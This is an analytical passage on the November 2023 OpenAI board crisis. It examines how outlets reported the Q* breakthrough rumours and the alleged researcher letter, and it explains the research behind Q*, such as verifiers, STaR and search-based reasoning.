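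Newton's argument about what OpenAI's board was for has held up well, but it doesn't fully explain why these directors acted. Nearly all his evidence concerned speed and divided attention, and much of it came from other outlets. He came closest to the later testimony in a single aside, when he asked what Altman had told the board about his outside ventures, and when. He also wrote, mistakenly, that Hoffman co-founded a rival two months after leaving the board. Dastin had already named Inflection as one of Hoffman's companies when Hoffman left.

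### What Newton found out afterwards

Over the next week, Newton spent several days talking to sources close to OpenAI and its board. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* contains his most important original reporting on the crisis, including his report that the board had never received a letter about Q*.

Newton reported that once the directors knew they had a majority, they felt they had to move before Altman heard about it, because they expected him to muster enormous resources against them. In their hurry they failed to plan for what would follow, starting with the employees' disbelief. Sutskever's testimony about his fear of leaks and WilmerHale's criticism of the rush both support this account. It also helps explain the haste, since giving Altman a chance to respond, which WilmerHale faulted the board for not doing, would have alerted him, which the directors were trying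 to avoid.

Newton also questioned the common view that the board had simply lost. Altman's side had demanded that he be reinstated and that every director resign. By holding out, the directors kept D'Angelo on the board, gave departing members some say in choosing new ones, and secured an independent investigation. "It's not nothing," Newton wrote. Semafor reported on 29 November that Altman and Brockman had also pushed at first to keep their own seats. People close to the directors had a reason to present the outcome favourably, but the directors did obtain these terms.

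Newton also reported that OpenAI had been looking for new directors since the departures earlier in the year, and that the board had talked to Bret Taylor but had been unable to agree on anyone. The board therefore already knew Taylor as a candidate when Bloomberg named him on 19 November as a future director. Newton did not say who had favoured or opposed him, so Taylor's earlier candidacy does not show whether he leaned towards Altman or the directors.

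Newton expected the former directors to speak eventually, to investigators or to the public, and they did both. He also warned that the investigation's results might stay private, and OpenAI released only a summary of them.

### The interview recorded two days too early

Newton hosts the New York Times podcast Hard Fork with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the newspaper. They interviewed Altman on Wednesday 15 November. Newton wrote in Platformer that he had run into Altman a few days before OpenAI's developer conference, and that Altman had suggested a conversation about the long-term future of AI. The hosts asked Altman about copyright, open-source development, building AI responsibly and avoiding worst-case scenarios.

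The hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, released their interview with Altman on the Monday after the firing, in a 94-minute emergency episode titled *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman* (2023). They began the episode by discussing the weekend's events. The episode description stated, prematurely, that Microsoft had hired Altman. On 24 November The Daily, the newspaper's general news podcast, reran the interview as *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman* (2023). Its producers presented it as a way to understand how Altman had become "a figure of controversy inside the company he co-founded".

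The interview records how Altman talked about AI in his last days before the firing, when he had no apparent reason to defend himself against the board. Neither host knew there was a dispute to ask about. A listener might have concluded that the directors objected to his ambition, but could not tell from a conversation about the future of AI whether he had been candid with them.

The Times has since sued OpenAI and Microsoft for alleged copyright violations, as StationLM notes in a summary of a later Hard Fork episode. The newspaper filed the suit in late December 2023, a month after these episodes. The suit does not discredit the November coverage, but it gives the Times a financial stake in a dispute with OpenAI when the podcast covers the company again.

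### Big Technology's commentary

Kantrowitz covered the firing mainly in conversations with other journalists. He recorded an emergency podcast with Sharon Goldman of VentureBeat, then a short solo episode. *What We Know About Sam Altman's Ouster, The Morning After* (Kantrowitz, 2023), the solo episode, covered what "might've happened" and how the firing would change competition between AI companies. On 20 November he and Dan Primack of Axios discussed how the board's structure had made the firing possible. They also discussed Altman's "apparent move to Microsoft", a more cautious description than Hard Fork's on the same day, and whether he would stay there.

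In *Sam Altman Returns To OpenAI*, Kantrowitz (2023) called the deal a "counter-coup" that had removed three of the directors behind the firing. He argued that OpenAI would not simply go back to normal and that Microsoft had won because it had regained stability. Albergotti had earlier also thought Microsoft was winning, but for nearly the opposite reason, since he expected it to absorb OpenAI's staff while OpenAI declined.

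## The reports that a breakthrough called Q* led to the firing

On Wednesday 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, The Information and Reuters both reported that the company's researchers had made an advance with a model called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve simple mathematical problems. Reuters also reported that several researchers had written to the board about the danger before it fired Altman. If so, the directors had a more dramatic reason for firing him than any they gave in their statement.

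### The theory before Q*

People had guessed at a breakthrough before the public had heard of Q*. On 16 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco, Altman said that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently in the previous couple of weeks, he had been in the room when "we sort of push the veil of ignorance back". He did not say what the latest advance was, and chief executives often hint at coming advances. But after the board fired him the next day, people began to see the remark as a possible clue to the reason.

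On 20 November the business magazine Fast Company published an article in which Mark Sullivan asked whether an AGI breakthrough had caused the "OpenAI drama". The Pixel Envy blog post *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that Sullivan's only source was a "popular theory on X", and that he did not link to the posts. The blogger had recommended the article earlier in the week and now retracted the recommendation. By then, though, the reports about Q* seemed to have confirmed Sullivan's guess.

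### What The Information and Reuters each reported

The Information reported that Q* could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before, and that the discovery behind it would let OpenAI build far more powerful models. It also reported, in a passage that Newton quoted in Platformer, that Q* had "raised concerns among some staff" about whether the company had proper safeguards for selling such advanced AI. Victor and colleagues had similarly reported on the night of the firing that employees disagreed about safety. Staff could have had these worries without the directors hearing of them or acting on them.

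In *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) of Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that several researchers had sent the directors a letter about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The reporters had not seen the letter, and their sources did not specify the safety concerns in it. Reuters also could not verify what Q* could do. One source said that, given vast computing resources, it performed at the level of grade-school students, and that this made researchers very optimistic about its future.

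The reporters also said that the people who wrote the letter had not responded to requests for comment. Reuters therefore seems to have known, or thought it knew, who some of them were, which is weak evidence that a letter of some kind existed.

Reuters revised the story at least twice, and copies on other news sites preserve the different versions. In what appears to be the earliest version, Reuters called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman", and one source said that Murati had told employees the letter "precipitated the board's actions". In a later version, which includes a comment OpenAI made after publication, Reuters called the letter only "a key development ahead of" the firing. The source now said that Murati had mentioned Q* and said that the board had received a letter before the weekend's events, but no longer said that she had blamed the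 letter for those events.

The headline changed in the same direction. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the Reuters story at a web address that still contains the older wording, in which a letter "precipitated" the firing. In the headline on the page, researchers warned the board "ahead of" the firing. Reuters no longer claimed that the warning caused the firing, only that it came first, although readers who saw the two events together would probably still have connected them.

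Reuters also made smaller changes that mattered. It first reported that the researchers "sent" the board a letter, but in what seems to be the final text it said they "wrote" one, which fits better with a letter that never arrived. It also stopped saying that Altman had hinted at the summit that AGI was in sight and referred instead to "major advances", which is all his words support. Every version described the letter as "one factor among a longer list of grievances". That was hard to reconcile with calling the letter the catalyst, and most people who repeated the story left that description out.

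### The denials

In OpenAI's first reply, spokesperson Lindsey Held Bolton said that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about but "did not comment on the accuracy of the information". The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) presented this as a refutation of Reuters. Bolton contradicted the claim that Murati had confirmed the story, an important part of Reuters' evidence, but did not say whether the board had received a letter.

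The Verge also had an anonymous source, who denied that any letter about a breakthrough had reached the directors and said OpenAI's research progress had played no part in the firing. Newton's sources also told him that the board had received no such letter. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) summarises a report by the news site The Messenger, in which two people familiar with the board's thinking gave the same denial and added that it was unclear whether anyone had ever written the letter.

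In a broader statement to The Atlantic, an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the researchers' concerns had led to the board's actions. That leaves open whether researchers had raised concerns. Two people familiar with Q* confirmed to the magazine that OpenAI was working on it and had applied it to math problems. They doubted that it was the kind of breakthrough that should make anyone fear for humanity, but said some colleagues were worried. After his return, Altman avoided a question about Q* but did not deny that the project existed.

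When Toner left the board at the end of November, she wrote publicly that the decision to fire Altman had been about the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She did not mention Q*, and she was responding more to the claim that the board wanted to slow the company down than to the reports of a breakthrough. Her denial still bears on those reports, because directors who had just learned of a discovery that threatened humanity would presumably have wanted to slow down.

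The board probably never received the letter. The number of sources does not settle the matter, since Reuters had two, and The Verge, The Messenger and Newton may all have been talking to the same few people. But a researcher who had signed a letter, or heard that colleagues had, could sincerely believe that it had reached the directors, while only the directors and people close to them would know whether it had. They also had little reason to hide it, because many people in Silicon Valley were demanding that the board give a serious reason for firing Altman, and a written warning from its own researchers would have been one. They might have wanted to avoid looking like alarmists, but on balance their denials are more credible than Reuters' account.

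That does not quite rule out a role for Q*. Newton claimed in his heading that the board had received no "formal communication" about it, but the directors could have learned of it without a letter, because Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of them. The missing letter is therefore weaker evidence against the breakthrough explanation than Shear's denial that a specific safety dispute was behind the firing, WilmerHale's findings, and above all the year or more that Sutskever had spent considering Altman's removal.

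### How the story spread

Elon Musk had encouraged the idea of a hidden cause before Reuters published its Q* report. In *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*, Mollman (2023) recounts that on the weekend of the firing Musk called on the board to explain such drastic action. When someone on X suggested there might be a "bombshell variable" unknown to the public, he replied, "Exactly." The day after the Q* reports, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Andreessen had often ridiculed people who fear AI, so he may have been at least half joking. Musk answered that something had "scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam".

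The question became a running joke well suited to spreading the theory, because anyone who repeated it was assuming that Sutskever had seen something. Mollman called the answer a mystery, but a few paragraphs later the article described the Reuters report, where readers could find an answer.

Other journalists made the story more definite when they retold it. In *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, Hetzner (2023) wrote for Fortune that Altman "may have referenced Q*" at the summit. Hetzner also wrote that, according to Reuters' sources, the letter had reignited tensions over how fast Altman was commercialising the technology. Reuters had listed commercialisation among the board's other grievances, and its sources did not say that the letter had revived it. At one point Hetzner even described the letter as sent "by the board".

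TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company* was much more careful in its text than in its headline. It conceded that connecting the discovery to the board's actions "might be a stretch", because the breakthrough had reportedly come months earlier and had led Sutskever and Jan Leike to form the Superalignment team to develop safeguards for superintelligence. The date also counts against the theory that Altman's summit remark referred to the breakthrough, because he was talking about the last couple of weeks. The Verge mentioned a recent demonstration of Q* inside OpenAI, and Altman may have meant that or something else.

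People were discussing three different letters that week, which added to the confusion. In one, more than 700 employees demanded Altman's return. In another, which appeared briefly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, anonymous former staff accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation" in an "insatiable pursuit" of AGI. Musk linked to it on X and wrote that the concerns seemed worth investigating. Nobody has published the third, the Q* letter. A casual reader could easily have merged the last two into a single warning about AGI from inside OpenAI, because the text of one was available and a news agency had reported on the other. The anonymous former staff gave no specifics, and Newton reported that the board had never received their letter either.

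The Information tried to calm things down the following week. In a newsletter headlined "Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI", Palazzolo wrote that it had been "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters. She still thought it was a big deal that a model could solve unfamiliar mathematical problems, but she included the argument of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, that people should not get too worked up. He had responded to the news by mocking Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's technology and had just generated a claim that Australia does not exist. But Palazzolo's caution was about the technology, so a reader could accept all of it and still believe that the board had panicked.

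### Q* in the sworn evidence

Musk's lawsuit allowed his lawyers to ask Sutskever under oath what had scared him. In the parts of the October 2025 deposition that cover Sutskever's memo, its origins and how long he had wanted Altman removed, neither he nor the lawyers mention Q* or a letter from researchers. He said that most of what he had seen was Murati's screenshots.

Coverage of the 2026 trial points the same way. Robertson and colleagues' notes on Toner's and Murati's testimony don't mention Q* or the letter. The subject could have come up when Toner talked about how hard it is to test AI models for safety and called building them "more like alchemy than chemistry". Murati's message to staff had supposedly confirmed the letter, but the notes on her testimony are about Altman's management and the risk that OpenAI would fall apart. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year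 gathering proof* (2026) opens with his testimony that he had spent about a year gathering proof of Altman's dishonesty for the board.

The witnesses' silence is weaker evidence than a denial would be, because witnesses answer only the questions lawyers ask. But Musk's lawyers were trying to show that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. If they had had proof that researchers warned the board about a dangerous discovery, they would probably have made it a prominent part of the trial.

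### What Q* probably was

OpenAI did not explain Q* at the time, but it had already published some of the research that probably led to it. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* pieced together a likely account of Q* from those papers. The author, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, had no inside sources and called the result an educated guess.

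A language model often gets a long calculation wrong if it has to answer immediately. It does better if it writes out its steps, because it can use them as scratch paper. In 2021 OpenAI published a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems and a method for solving them. One model wrote 100 step-by-step solutions to a problem, a second model called a verifier rated them, and the system returned the highest-rated one. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger without a verifier.

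This is an example of test-time computation, or letting a model do more work on a question before it answers instead of training a larger model. According to The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, The Information reported that the idea played an important role in the Q* work.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time, so each try fails with probability 0.8. If it makes ten independent tries, the probability that all of them fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. A perfect checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, so adding it raises the success rate from 20% to about 89% without any improvement in the model itself.

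Real systems do worse than this. A model that misreads a question once will often misread it again, so the tries are not independent, and a verifier can score a convincing wrong answer above a correct one. With 100 tries, the formula gives a chance of about two in ten billion that all of them fail. Almost all the remaining errors then come from these two weaknesses, so improving the checking makes more sense than adding tries.

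OpenAI next worked on checking solutions. In a May 2023 paper, its researchers trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution instead of the whole, and got better results on harder problems. They had no good way to judge the steps automatically, so the company hired people to rate 800,000 of them. Understanding AI argued that further progress would require automatic checking, and that if OpenAI had made such a breakthrough, it must have done so in the few months after that paper.

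A model can also learn from its own successes. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford described a method for this called STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The model writes out its reasoning on many problems with known answers. The researchers keep the solutions that end in the right answer, train the model on those, and repeat the process with the improved model. Nobody has to write the reasoning by hand. But a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and then learn that reasoning, which is one reason to check each step.

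Some problems also require a model to go back and start again. Understanding AI asked GPT-4 to seat 15 quarrelsome wedding guests at five tables. It filled three tables sensibly, but the remaining guests could not sit together, even though none of its earlier choices had been wrong in itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, handled a similar difficulty by exploring many possible continuations before choosing a move. Understanding AI guessed that Q* was an attempt to combine this sort of search with a language model, ideally one that also learned by trial and error. The name fits this guess, since researchers who study trial-and-error learning use the letter Q for a function that estimates how good a move is.

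Later events support much of this guess. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and one of its sources compared the work to STaR. OpenAI released the o1 model that September. Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* identifies o1 as Strawberry and describes it as a merger of language models with AlphaGo-style learning that improves with more time to think. The link between Strawberry and o1 is therefore well documented, but the link between Q* and Strawberry depends on Reuters' anonymous sources.

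If that link is right, the discovery said to threaten humanity went on sale within a year, in a model that Sequoia called "admittedly better at math than essay writing". The researchers who were optimistic about Q* still had good reason to be. Brown, who joined OpenAI in 2023, wrote in June of that year that a general version of these methods might be 1,000 times slower and more expensive to run, and asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 and that AI helped to prove in November 2026.
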